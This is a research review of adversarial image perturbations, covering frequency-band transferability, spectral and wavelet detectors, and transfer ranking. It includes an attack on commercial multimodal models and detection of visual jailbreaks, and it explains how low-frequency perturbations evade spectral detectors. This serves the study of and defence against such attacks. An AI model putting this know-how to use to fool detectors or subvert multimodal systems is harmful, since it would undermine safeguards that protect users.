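Even so, the lowest frequencies were unusually effective for their number. The 4 × 4 mask keeps only 1.6% of the frequency components. If the success rates include ordinary mistakes, attacks from the adversarially trained surrogate added about 7 percentage points of error with this mask and 25 points with no mask, so the lowest frequencies alone achieved over a quarter of the effect.

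Low-frequency perturbations were also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they were perceptible on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, although they didn't significantly change how a person would interpret the image. Maiya and colleagues found them imperceptible on larger datasets, but with a budget of only 4/255.

### Why coarse patterns might transfer

One explanation is that networks learn similar coarse features, such as shapes and shading, but respond differently to fine detail. The low-frequency part of a surrogate's gradient would then resemble the target's, while much of the high-frequency part would be specific to the surrogate.

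Wujunde (2019), in *Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions*, suggests that the network's architecture produces some of this fine detail. Backpropagation through convolutional layers can leave a grid-like pattern in the gradient that grows stronger with more layers. To test whether coarser patterns are more general, Wujunde built "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but which a network assigns to a particular class with high confidence.

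Fooling images built on VGG19 with no frequency constraint made four other networks choose the intended class only 1% to 2% of the time. A method that limited high frequencies by working in the Fourier domain raised this to between 72% and 83%, and the most successful method reached 91% to 96%. But another method meant to produce low-frequency images reached at most 1%, so coarseness alone wasn't enough for transfer. The results show that networks share some coarse patterns, but these were entire synthetic images with no perturbation budget, and small perturbations may not exploit those patterns equally well.

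In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) fine-tune a surrogate model until its outputs resemble those of an independently trained "witness" model. Small perturbations computed on the fine-tuned surrogate transfer better, although no step in the procedure targets low frequencies.

Ma and colleagues then compared the DCTs of perturbations built before and after fine-tuning, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The surrogates were ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, and the perturbations had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The main difference was that the perturbations had more low-frequency content after fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that the attacks were using more of the features that models share.

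Fine-tuning also made the surrogate smoother, which could improve transfer by itself. ResNet50's average input gradient shrank by 43% on clean images and by 62% on images attacked with PGD. We therefore can't determine from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the change in frequency. The comparison also used absolute differences between coefficients, so a band that was already strong could show a large difference after a small proportional change.

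### The band depends on the data and the training

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial perturbations built on ordinary models were more high-frequency, and that adversarial training shifted them towards low frequencies. If coarse features were the main weakness that models share, we might instead expect adversarial perturbations to be mostly low-frequency.

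They also added noise along one Fourier wave at a time. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ordinary models were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On CIFAR-10, they also tested an adversarially trained model, which was much more robust to high frequencies than the ordinary model but slightly less robust to the lowest ones. When they confined noise to a small square of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. This fits Sharma and colleagues' explanation for the weakness of defended models.

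Models can also classify images using fine detail that people barely notice. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on severely filtered images. Accuracy was about 50% with only high frequencies and above 30% with only low frequencies, which made the images look like blobs of colour. Fine detail therefore carries information about the label, and there is no reason to expect different networks to learn to use it in entirely different ways.

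Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies in a PGD perturbation most affected a model's output. They argue that no single frequency band characterises adversarial examples, because the band depends on the dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Towards high frequencies | Towards low frequencies |
| TinyImageNet and ImageNet | Low to middle frequencies | More concentrated at low to middle frequencies |

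The pattern also held for other architectures, image sizes and an ℓ2 attack. In another experiment, removing 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum during training reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet, so the models trained on larger images relied much more on coarse information.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also finds that a perturbation's spectrum depends on both the dataset and the model's preference for certain frequencies. Its ordinary CIFAR-10 models were vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, a less one-sided result than Maiya and colleagues report.

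Some of the disagreement arises because the papers define "low" differently. Maiya and colleagues count the first 33 of 64 frequencies as low, or 52%. Sharma and colleagues' main low-frequency mask keeps 18% of frequencies. One of Yin and colleagues' measurements counts 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 components as high, leaving 29% as low. By that definition, noise with energy spread evenly over all frequencies is 71% high-frequency, so a high-frequency share above one half doesn't indicate a preference for fine detail.

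Two perturbations with the same spectrum can also affect a model differently. Yin and colleagues created random noise whose typical strength at each frequency matched that of simulated fog. Training on this noise made the model worse at handling fog, with accuracy at the highest severity falling from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the model became more robust to low-frequency noise. Band energies don't capture how the waves line up to form a pattern, which can matter as much as their strength.

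An experiment in *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023) suggests that high frequencies can also mislead several models. The researchers replaced the fine detail of 1,000 ImageNet images with that of a picture of a bull mastiff. Five networks then misclassified between 21% and 42% of the images. If these figures include ordinary mistakes, the effect is much smaller. For example, Inception-v3 misclassified 32.5% of the images, but its usual error rate is about 22%.

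### What attacks from 2026 show about frequency bands

Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, argue that the surrogate's high frequencies are worth keeping. They compared the gradients of two ImageNet networks. The ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy was 1.75 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.88 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Perturbations built on ResNet-50 may transfer poorly to vision transformers partly because of this mismatch.

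Season treats the two bands separately and puts more of the fine detail in the background. When it was combined with eight existing attacks on ResNet-50, it raised their average success rate on eight other networks by 6.6 percentage points. Two of the attacks gained about 16 points each, and the other six gained 3.6 on average. Across 20 further combinations of surrogate, budget and attack, the change ranged from −0.6 to +3.6 points and averaged 1.1.

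In a smaller test, separating the bands alone raised success on ViT-B/16 from 29.9% to 33.9% but made almost no difference on ResNet-101. Directing fine detail to the background then raised success on ResNet-101 by about 2 points. High frequencies can therefore contribute to transfer, at least between convolutional networks.

Two of the existing attacks in the paper also show what may happen when an attacker suppresses high frequencies. The translation-invariant attack smooths the gradient, while the momentum attack uses it as it is.

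| Target | Momentum attack | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 90.4% | 75.2% |
| VGG-19 | 77.4% | 64.7% |
| Swin-T | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Average over all eight targets | 63.7% | 53.5% |

The smoothed attack did worse on every target except ViT-B/16. Other differences between the attacks, such as the use of momentum, may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding that low-frequency attacks transfer no better between undefended models.

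*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach to gradients. Its method, FRA-Attack, uses three openly available image encoders as surrogates to attack multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. It weakens the high frequencies in the input gradient, on the assumption that they are mostly specific to the surrogates. But it also tries to match the high-frequency features of a chosen target image.

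These two steps don't conflict, because they use "frequency" differently. In the gradient it means variation between pixels, while in the features it means variation along the sequence of patches into which the encoder divides the image. A feature that changes abruptly from one patch to the next is therefore high-frequency even if the object it represents is large.

The table shows how often an automated judge found that the model's description of the altered image matched the chosen target image. The ℓ∞ budget was 16/255.

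| Version of the attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| Without high-frequency feature matching | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

Weakening high frequencies in the gradient added 5.5 points on GPT-5.4 and 4.1 on Claude Opus 4.6 but subtracted 2.3 on Gemini 3 Flash. With about 1,000 image pairs, the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. Weakening the high frequencies gradually worked better than cutting them off sharply, which suggests that high frequencies contain some information useful to the attacker.

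In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) question the practice of choosing a frequency band, arguing that existing attacks favour certain frequencies without a theoretical justification. Their attack uses Gabor frames, which are overlapping sets of short waves, each with a position, direction and frequency. It can therefore combine coarse and fine patterns in particular parts of the image. They compare it with AutoAttack, which works on pixels, and F-PGD, an earlier Fourier-based attack. The table gives average success rates on models other than the surrogate.

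| Models | Gabor-based attack | AutoAttack | F-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, defended | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |

The Gabor-based attack's lead is hard to interpret because it had a different kind of perturbation budget. Kouni and colleagues gave its set of allowed perturbations the same volume as the set allowed by the ℓ∞ limit, but sets of equal volume can contain very different perturbations. In two dimensions, a circle of radius 1 has the same area as an ellipse with semi-axes of 10 and 0.1, so an attacker who needs only the long direction can move ten times as far in the ellipse. On the example images, the Gabor-based attack preserved visual structure better by a standard measure, but that doesn't make the budgets equal.

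AutoAttack and F-PGD had the same ℓ∞ budget, so their results are easier to compare. F-PGD did slightly better on defended models but worse on ordinary ones, where the gap was 16 points on CIFAR-100. Working with frequencies therefore gave no consistent advantage. The comparison is limited, though, because AutoAttack wasn't designed for transfer and F-PGD doesn't test low frequencies alone.

### How well low-frequency content predicts transfer

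Low-frequency content is most informative about transfer when the target is an adversarially trained ImageNet model and the attack is untargeted. But the clearest evidence comes from defences built in 2017, and a newer defence that covers low frequencies could remove the advantage of low-frequency perturbations. For ordinary convolutional networks, a larger low-frequency share doesn't reliably mean better transfer, and suppressing fine detail may reduce it. Results for vision transformers and commercial multimodal models are mixed, so the particular target matters more than the frequency band.

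These experiments also compare average success rates between methods of building perturbations. None of them measures the low-frequency share of each perturbation and checks whether images with larger shares transferred more often. A method can produce perturbations with larger low-frequency shares and transfer better on average even if the share is a weak predictor of which of its images will transfer.

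## Detectors based on Fourier and wavelet features

A perturbation that looks random in the pixels can leave a regular trace in an image's spectrum. Detectors that search for this trace catch FGSM and PGD easily, even without running the classifier, but mostly miss attacks that make the smallest change needed to fool the classifier. They should also do poorly on low-frequency perturbations, because natural images already have most of their energy at low frequencies, but very few studies have tested this prediction.

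### How SpectralDefense works

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, describe four detectors that follow the same steps:

1. Apply the two-dimensional DFT to each colour channel of the image, or to each feature map (the grid of values that one filter in an inner layer produces).
2. Keep either the magnitude of every coefficient or its phase (its angle).
3. Join these numbers into one list. A CIFAR-10 image gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them.
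4. Train a logistic regression to separate clean images from attacked ones using these lists.

With magnitudes as input, the logistic regression learns how strongly each frequency counts for or against an attack.

Harder and colleagues defended VGG-16 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They attacked test images that the network had classified correctly, kept the altered images that fooled it, and paired each with its clean original. This gave about 8,000 pairs for CIFAR-10 and 7,000 for CIFAR-100. FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. They used a separate detector for each attack.

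The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10. The feature-map detectors use six of the network's layers.

| Attack | Image, magnitude | Feature maps, magnitude | Feature maps, phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| PGD | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| DeepFool | 0.606 | 0.803 | 0.922 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.561 | 0.777 | 0.933 |

The phase of the image itself was almost useless, with detection rates of 50.5% to 52.8% for every attack. Feature maps helped most against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. For these two attacks, phase worked better than magnitude on CIFAR-10, but magnitude worked better on CIFAR-100, with AUCs of 0.910 and 0.930 compared with 0.844 and 0.840 for phase.

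### Frequency or depth?

Much of the feature-map detectors' success against DeepFool may come from the depth of the layers they use rather than from the Fourier transform. When Harder and colleagues tried groups of layers separately, the AUC for detecting DeepFool from Fourier magnitudes rose from 0.621 with the image and first layer to 0.948 with the last six layers.

Those last layers have hardly any frequencies to measure. The number of features listed for them matches maps of 2 × 2 values or a single value. The DFT of a 2 × 2 map consists of the sum of its four values and three differences between them. All four are real numbers, so their phase can only be 0 or 180 degrees and records only their sign. A comparison with a logistic regression trained on the untransformed activations would show how much the transform adds.

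Harder and colleagues also trained image detectors on parts of the spectrum. They give the ranges below for the 32 coefficients in each direction, and the figures are AUCs.

| Range of coefficients | Basic iterative method | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.538 | 0.503 |
| 8–16 | 0.980 | 0.609 |
| 16–24 | 0.985 | 0.626 |
| 24–32 | 0.590 | 0.507 |

They treat the first range as the lowest frequencies and the last as the highest, and conclude that attacks mainly affect the middle. But in the usual order of DFT coefficients, those beyond 16 repeat the lower frequencies. If the ranges follow that order, the first and last rows of the table both describe low frequencies, and the two middle rows describe high ones. This reading would fit the near symmetry of the results and the finding by Maiya and colleagues that perturbations built on ordinary CIFAR-10 models tend towards high frequencies.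 On either reading, the lowest frequencies alone gave the detector almost no information.

### Why a spectrum hides low-frequency perturbations

Suppose a clean image has energy 10,000 in its low-frequency band and 10 in its high-frequency band, and an attacker adds a perturbation of energy 5. If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the image, the energies add. A perturbation entirely in the low band then raises the energy there by 0.05%, to 10,005, while one entirely in the high band raises the energy there by 50%, to 15.

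Without the clean original, the detector has to compare the received image with clean images in general. A 1% variation in the low-band energy of clean images is 100, twenty times the energy of the perturbation. High-band energy would have to vary by 50% to hide the same perturbation.

The energies of the image and the perturbation add exactly only if the two have no overlap. With 100 coefficients in each band, chance overlap would typically raise or lower the low-band energy by about 45, nine times what the perturbation itself adds. In the high band, it would change the energy by about 1.4, too little to hide the perturbation's increase of 5.

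Some transfer attacks put most of their energy in the low band. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) measured this for three attacks on face images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The last column applies the measured shares to a perturbation of energy 5 in the example above.

| Attack | Share of energy at low frequencies | Increase in high-band energy |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 35.8% | 32% |
| Momentum with random resizing | 49.2% | 25% |
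| Translation-invariant (smoothed gradient) | 90.8% | 5% |

At equal total energy, the translation-invariant attack's perturbation has about a seventh as much high-band energy as the momentum attack's. A detector that relies on high frequencies should therefore be much worse at detecting it, even though low-frequency perturbations tend to be easier for people to see.

### AutoAttack with smaller budgets

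*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) used the magnitude detectors to defend wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against AutoAttack. It tested one detector that used only the image and another that used feature maps, and in most cases replaced the logistic regression with a random forest.

Their abstract gives the image-only detector's accuracy on ImageNet as 99.3% at ε = 8/255, but this is the share of attacks it caught. They also report the F1 score, which depends on both false alarms and missed attacks. If the test sets had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, we can calculate the false-positive rate from these two figures. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks caught, then the false-positive rate calculated this way.

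| ε | CIFAR-10, image only | ImageNet, image only | ImageNet, feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% / 4% | 99% / 29% | 99% / 5% |
| 4/255 | 100% / 13% | 91% / 45% | 97% / 10% |
| 2/255 | 95% / 28% | 72% / 67% | 83% / 19% |
| 1/255 | 77% / 41% | 56% / 55% | 69% / 35% |
| 0.5/255 | 53% / 41% | 58% / 55% | 59% / 41% |

At 8/255, the image-only detector on ImageNet would wrongly flag more than a quarter of clean images. At 2/255 and below, it was barely better than guessing.

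At a perturbation budget of 1/255, AutoAttack still fooled the undefended network 99.9% of the time on ImageNet, but only 49.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. These were direct attacks. Attacks that rely on transfer usually need a larger budget, which may make them easier to detect.

The results also depend on which part of AutoAttack produced the image. In its standard mode, AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, trying each one only on images where the earlier ones failed. On an undefended network, the first attack, a version of PGD, probably produced nearly all the examples. Lorenz and colleagues therefore also tested the four attacks separately at 8/255. The table gives F1 scores in percent; random guessing would score about 50.

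| Attack | CIFAR-10, image only | CIFAR-10, feature maps | ImageNet, image only | ImageNet, feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 94 | 96 | 82 | 97 |
| PGD, targeted | 91 | 93 | 77 | 96 |
| FAB | 60 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Square Attack | 64 | 75 | 78 | 92 |

Both detectors nearly failed on FAB, which searches for a small perturbation, as DeepFool does. Using the feature maps did not improve detection of FAB, although it had improved detection of DeepFool in the SpectralDefense tests.

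### Small perturbations in large images

Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, tried to improve detection by combining the magnitude and phase of the image's DFT with an entropy map, which records how disordered the pixel values are around each point. They then used a convolutional network with three-dimensional filters to find patterns across positions and types of feature.

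The experiments used 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images from ten classes. The defended networks were VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 for ImageNet. The table gives detection accuracy.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| PGD | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| DeepFool | 72.6% | 51.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62.6% | 50.7% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the failures on ImageNet to the size of the perturbations. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner change an image only as much as they need to, and a larger image lets them spread that change over many more pixels. Each ImageNet image in this test had 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. FGSM's total change, relative to the brightness of the image, was about 18 times that of Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 and about 150 times on ImageNet.

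These ratios are more reliable than the sizes themselves, which may be reported on the wrong scale. With the stated budget of 0.03, FGSM should change a typical pixel by several percent of its brightness, but Shah and colleagues report average changes of 0.12% on CIFAR-10 and 0.07% on ImageNet.

The comparison with SpectralDefense covers only its image-magnitude detector, which had accuracies of 58.0% for DeepFool and 54.7% for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10. SpectralDefense's feature-map phase detector had already reached 86.1% and 86.8% with the same kind of network. For these two attacks, using the classifier's feature maps helped more than analyzing the image in a more elaborate way.

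The study suggests that image phase can be useful. On ImageNet, phase alone gave accuracies of 93.4% for FGSM and 90.9% for PGD, whereas Harder and colleagues got results close to guessing on CIFAR-10. Their logistic regression could only weigh each phase separately. A convolutional network can also use the relationships between phases, which may matter more. The different datasets could also have contributed to the gap in results.

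Because detection failed on the smallest perturbations, Shah and colleagues also trained a network to remove them. When this network used all three types of feature, Inception v3 correctly classified 72.1% of the cleaned DeepFool images and 69.2% of the cleaned Carlini-Wagner images.

### A second classifier with a wavelet layer

A Fourier coefficient describes a wave across the whole image, while a wavelet coefficient describes detail at a particular place. The simplest wavelet transform takes each 2 × 2 block of pixels and computes one scaled sum and three differences: left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other. Collecting these numbers over the image gives four smaller images, called sub-bands. One is a coarse copy of the original, and the other three contain fine detail in different directions.

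*Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses wavelets to build a second classifier, not to measure energy. This "dual" classifier has the same design as the defended classifier but begins with a layer that applies a wavelet transform and weights the sub-bands. Its decision boundary therefore differs somewhat from the defended classifier's.

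Tian and colleagues argue that adversarial examples tend to lie near highly curved parts of the decision boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary can change their label. Clean images usually lie further away, so the same shift has little effect on them. The detector runs each image through both classifiers and flags it if the inconsistency between their responses exceeds a threshold.

This approach doesn't require the perturbation to stand out in any frequency band, so a low-frequency perturbation has no automatic advantage against it. A highly transferable perturbation might, because if it fools the dual classifier in the same way as the original, the two classifiers agree on the wrong label and the inconsistency is small. The wavelet layer may make such agreement less likely, but the two classifiers otherwise share a design, so the detector could still miss the examples that transfer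 best. This is an inference from the method, not a measured result. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later tested the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

### FeatureLens and unseen attacks

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, reduce each image to 51 numbers, none of which involves the defended model:

- Nine describe the spectrum. They include the shares of energy in the low, middle and high bands and several measures of the spectrum's overall shape.
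- Thirty-nine describe the image gradient, the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Thirty-six of these form a histogram of the gradient's directions.
- Two describe the density of edges and the strength of texture.
- One measures how far the image lies from a reference set of clean images.

A small classifier uses these features to decide whether an input is adversarial. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a neural network with two hidden layers, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. When trained and tested on the same attack, XGBoost was at least 99.5% accurate on FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the DAmageNet dataset. The most influential features included the middle band's share of energy, the entropy of the spectrum, and one of the gradient directions.

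This study is unusually relevant to transfer because it uses DAmageNet, whose images were made by a deliberate attack, although Yang and colleagues describe them as naturally adversarial. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) altered 50,000 ImageNet validation images using VGG19 as the surrogate. Their attack disrupts the surrogate's attention map, which shows the parts of the image that most influence its decision, because such maps are similar across networks. All 13 ordinary networks they tested misclassified more than 85% of the images, and adversarially trained networks misclassified more than 70%. The average root-mean-square change was 7.23 levels out of 255, about the size of an FGSM perturbation at 7/255.

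The next table shows how well FeatureLens detected DAmageNet after training on a different attack. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUC.

| Training attack | Support vector machine | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.0% / 0.984 | 90.4% / 0.996 | 91.9% / 0.997 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 88.8% / 0.980 | 86.2% / 0.992 | 89.8% / 0.993 |

An AUC above 0.99 with an accuracy of about 90% means the detector ranked almost all attacked images above clean ones but had its threshold in the wrong place. A defender could correct the threshold with labelled examples of the new attack, but wouldn't have any if the attack was unseen.

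XGBoost separated Carlini-Wagner images from clean ones with 99.7% accuracy, which is surprising because Shah and colleagues reached 50.7% on ImageNet with far more detailed features. Larger perturbations could explain the gap, since the attack's confidence setting affects their size. Alternatively, the clean and attacked images may have been resized or compressed differently. A detector built on image statistics could then learn to recognise the processing instead of the attack. The same concern applies to DAmageNet.

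Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a linear classifier can separate clean and attacked images. The proof constructs a separate boundary between each clean image and its altered copy, so it requires the clean original. It doesn't show that a single boundary works for all images, so the evidence for FeatureLens comes from the experiments.

Yang and colleagues also tested the detector on visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Accuracy rose from 86.8% when the perturbation was limited to 16/255 to 98.2% when it was unlimited. They divided these images into training and test sets, so the detector may have been trained on the same attack.

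### Attacks hidden in super-resolution models

Most spectral detectors are designed to find energy that an attacker has added to an existing image. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, 2026) instead studies attacks on super-resolution models, which turn small images into larger, sharper ones. The attacker tampers with the model's weights so that its output looks normal but causes a classifier to mistake, for example, a war plane for a trailer truck.

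Super-resolution models normally add fine detail to images, so the detector has to distinguish high frequencies caused by an attack from legitimate ones. Reid and colleagues convert the model's output to greyscale and compute its power spectrum, the squared magnitude of each Fourier coefficient. They then average the power within each of 256 rings, which group waves of similar frequency regardless of direction. An XGBoost classifier uses these 256 averages to predict whether the model had been tampered with.

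They tested three super-resolution designs, SRCNN, EDSR and SwinIR, and compared the detector with the image-magnitude version of SpectralDefense. "Held out" means that the detector was trained only on the other two designs. The figures are AUCs.

| Design | Ring averages, same design | Magnitudes, same design | Ring averages, held out | Magnitudes, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 0.926 | 0.954 | 0.564 | 0.649 |
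| EDSR | 0.997 | 0.952 | 0.999 | 0.788 |
| SwinIR | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.936 | 0.844 |

When SRCNN was held out of training, the ring-average detector labelled every malicious SRCNN output as clean. The detector had learned to treat extra high-frequency power as a sign of attack, because tampering with EDSR and SwinIR raised the power at the highest frequencies. Tampering with SRCNN lowered it at most of these frequencies. Training on all three designs raised the AUC for SRCNN to 0.934.

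This resembles the reversal in gradient size under attacks that move inputs well past the decision boundary. A detector trained only on increases may misclassify an input that produces a decrease, even a noticeable one.

### The spectrum of a loss history

TRAIT, a detector presented in *From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), applies a Fourier transform to a compressed sequence of losses instead of the image. The defender saves a copy of the model after each round of training, about 100 copies in total. The detector runs the received image through every copy and computes each copy's loss, using the final model's prediction in place of the true label. A small network compresses this sequence of losses, and the Fourier transform turns the result into a spectrum. High frequencies in this spectrum represent rapid variation along the compressed sequence.

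TRAIT's last stage learns only from clean examples and flags anything unusual. At a false-positive rate of 1%, TRAIT caught between 96.3% and 99.8% of the examples from seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. It responds to small perturbations differently from the image-based detectors, catching more than 99% of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples but slightly fewer PGD examples at 16/255 than at 8/255. Its main drawback is that it runs about 100 models for every image.

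### Tests on low-frequency and transfer-oriented attacks

Sharma and colleagues had shown by 2019 that low-frequency perturbations could transfer well to defended ImageNet models. *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability* (2024) lists several later attacks that work directly on frequencies. LFAA, for example, adds misleading information to the low-frequency part of an image. AdvDrop removes detail, which could lower the high-frequency energy and so cause the same kind of reversal as SRCNN.

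None of these attacks appears in the tests of SpectralDefense, the AutoAttack detectors, Shah and colleagues' detector, FeatureLens, the super-resolution detector or TRAIT. The nearest substitute is Square Attack, which changes whole square patches and so produces coarser patterns than PGD. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score of Lorenz and colleagues' image-only detector fell from 94 on PGD to 64 on Square Attack. On ImageNet, the detector did only slightly worse on Square Attack than on PGD. Square Attack also creates sharp edges, which contain high frequencies, so these results are weak evidence about smooth perturbations.

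Harder and colleagues use the heading "attack transfer" for results from training a detector on one attack and testing it on another. For example, the image-magnitude detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 0.973 on the basic iterative method. Both attacks directly targeted the defended network.

The FeatureLens results on DAmageNet are therefore the only ones here for images designed to transfer. Its accuracy was 86% to 97% after training on other attacks, which suggests that such images can be recognised from their statistics. But DAmageNet's attack doesn't confine the perturbation to low frequencies, so we can't infer from these results how FeatureLens would handle an attack that does.

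The DAmageNet test also measures attack detection rather than transfer prediction, because Yang and colleagues gave every altered image the same label. Any one of the 13 networks may still correctly classify up to 15% of the images, about 7,500. Comparing a detector's scores for those images with its scores for the images that fool the same network would show whether the detector responds to transfer itself.

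## Predicting whether a particular input will transfer

To train or test a detector on transfer, researchers need to know which adversarial examples transfer, and ideally what distinguishes them from those that don't. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that it is practically impossible to predict whether a given example will fool a specific unknown model. That doesn't necessarily rule out ranking examples by how likely they are to transfer, as Levy, Amit and colleagues (2023) do in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. On ImageNet, more than 90% of their top-ranked examples transferred.

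### One surrogate and 100 targets

An example transfers if the clean and altered images lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary in the target as well as in the surrogate. Katzir and Elovici point out that the target's boundaries depend on its training data, its learning algorithm and, for neural networks, its random starting weights. An attacker might learn the first two but not the starting weights, so Katzir and Elovici gave the attacker everything else and measured how much uncertainty remained.

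For MNIST, they trained one convolutional network as the surrogate and 100 more as targets, which differed only in their starting weights. They built 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images and recorded the share of targets each one fooled. They ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 networks and 100 source images, and another on MNIST with 100 random forests as the targets. The last two columns of the table give standard deviations of the share fooled.

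| Targets | Average share of targets fooled | Spread within one source image | Spread over all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, MNIST | 8% | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| VGG-19 networks, CIFAR-10 | 36% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Random forests, MNIST | 74% | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The larger spread for random forests seems more likely to make transfer to them easier to predict, although Katzir and Elovici take it as a sign that prediction is even harder. A large spread between examples means that some fool most of the targets and others fool few, so knowing an example's average helps a lot in predicting whether it will fool any single target.

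Differences between examples account for 44% of the variance in whether an input transfers between the MNIST networks. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.074 for these networks, and differences between examples contribute 0.18², or 0.032. The same calculation gives 71% for the random forests and 88% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is doubtful because it would require nearly every example to fool almost all of the targets or almost none, and Katzir and Elovici say that perfect transfer was extremely rare.

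Most of the spread in transferability comes from the choice of source image. On MNIST, the standard deviation among examples built from the same image was a ninth of the overall standard deviation, so some images are much easier to attack in a way that transfers.

In another experiment, they built matching sets of examples on two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. The two sets had the same untargeted outcome 80% of the time, but this fell to 27% when they left out examples that fooled no target whichever surrogate was used. They conclude that an attacker can't predict transfer by testing in a laboratory. But the experiment compares two images, each altered using a different surrogate, and doesn't test whether a second model can judge an image built on the first. Leaving out the shared failures was also bound to lower the agreement, since they count as matching outcomes.

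The choice of attack also made prediction harder. Katzir and Elovici used a version of HopSkipJump, which moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and produces examples very close to it. A slight difference between that boundary and the target's can then determine whether an example transfers. Examples that use the full perturbation budget may well be more predictable.

### Expected transferability

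Levy and colleagues consider the set of all models that fit what the attacker knows about the target, rather than trying to predict the outcome for one target. They define an example's expected transferability as the probability that it fools a model drawn at random from this set.

They propose two ways to estimate it, both using n extra surrogates that played no part in building the example:

share fooled = (1/n) Σ [fⱼ(x′) ≠ y]

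average doubt = (1/n) Σ (1 − pⱼ(y))

Here x′ is the altered image, y is its true label, and pⱼ(y) is the probability surrogate j assigns to y. The square bracket equals 1 if surrogate j misclassifies the image and 0 otherwise.

With only three extra surrogates, the share of them fooled has four possible values, so many examples tie. Suppose all three misclassify two images, giving the true label probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 for the first image and 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02 for the second. The share fooled is 1 for both. The average doubt, which is one minus the mean probability of the true label, is 0.60 for the first and 0.97 for the second, so it ranks the second image as more likely to transfer.

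They measure a ranking's quality by its "transferability at k", the share of the k highest-ranked examples that fool the target. If k covers every example, this is the ordinary success rate. Setting k to 1 corresponds to an attacker who has a single attempt.

The table gives results for PGD on ImageNet, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of 4/255. Levy and colleagues ranked the examples by average doubt and excluded images that were misclassified before the attack.

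| Target | All examples | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 39.1% | 94.6% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.5% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 27.4% | 86.9% | 96.2% | 98.8% |
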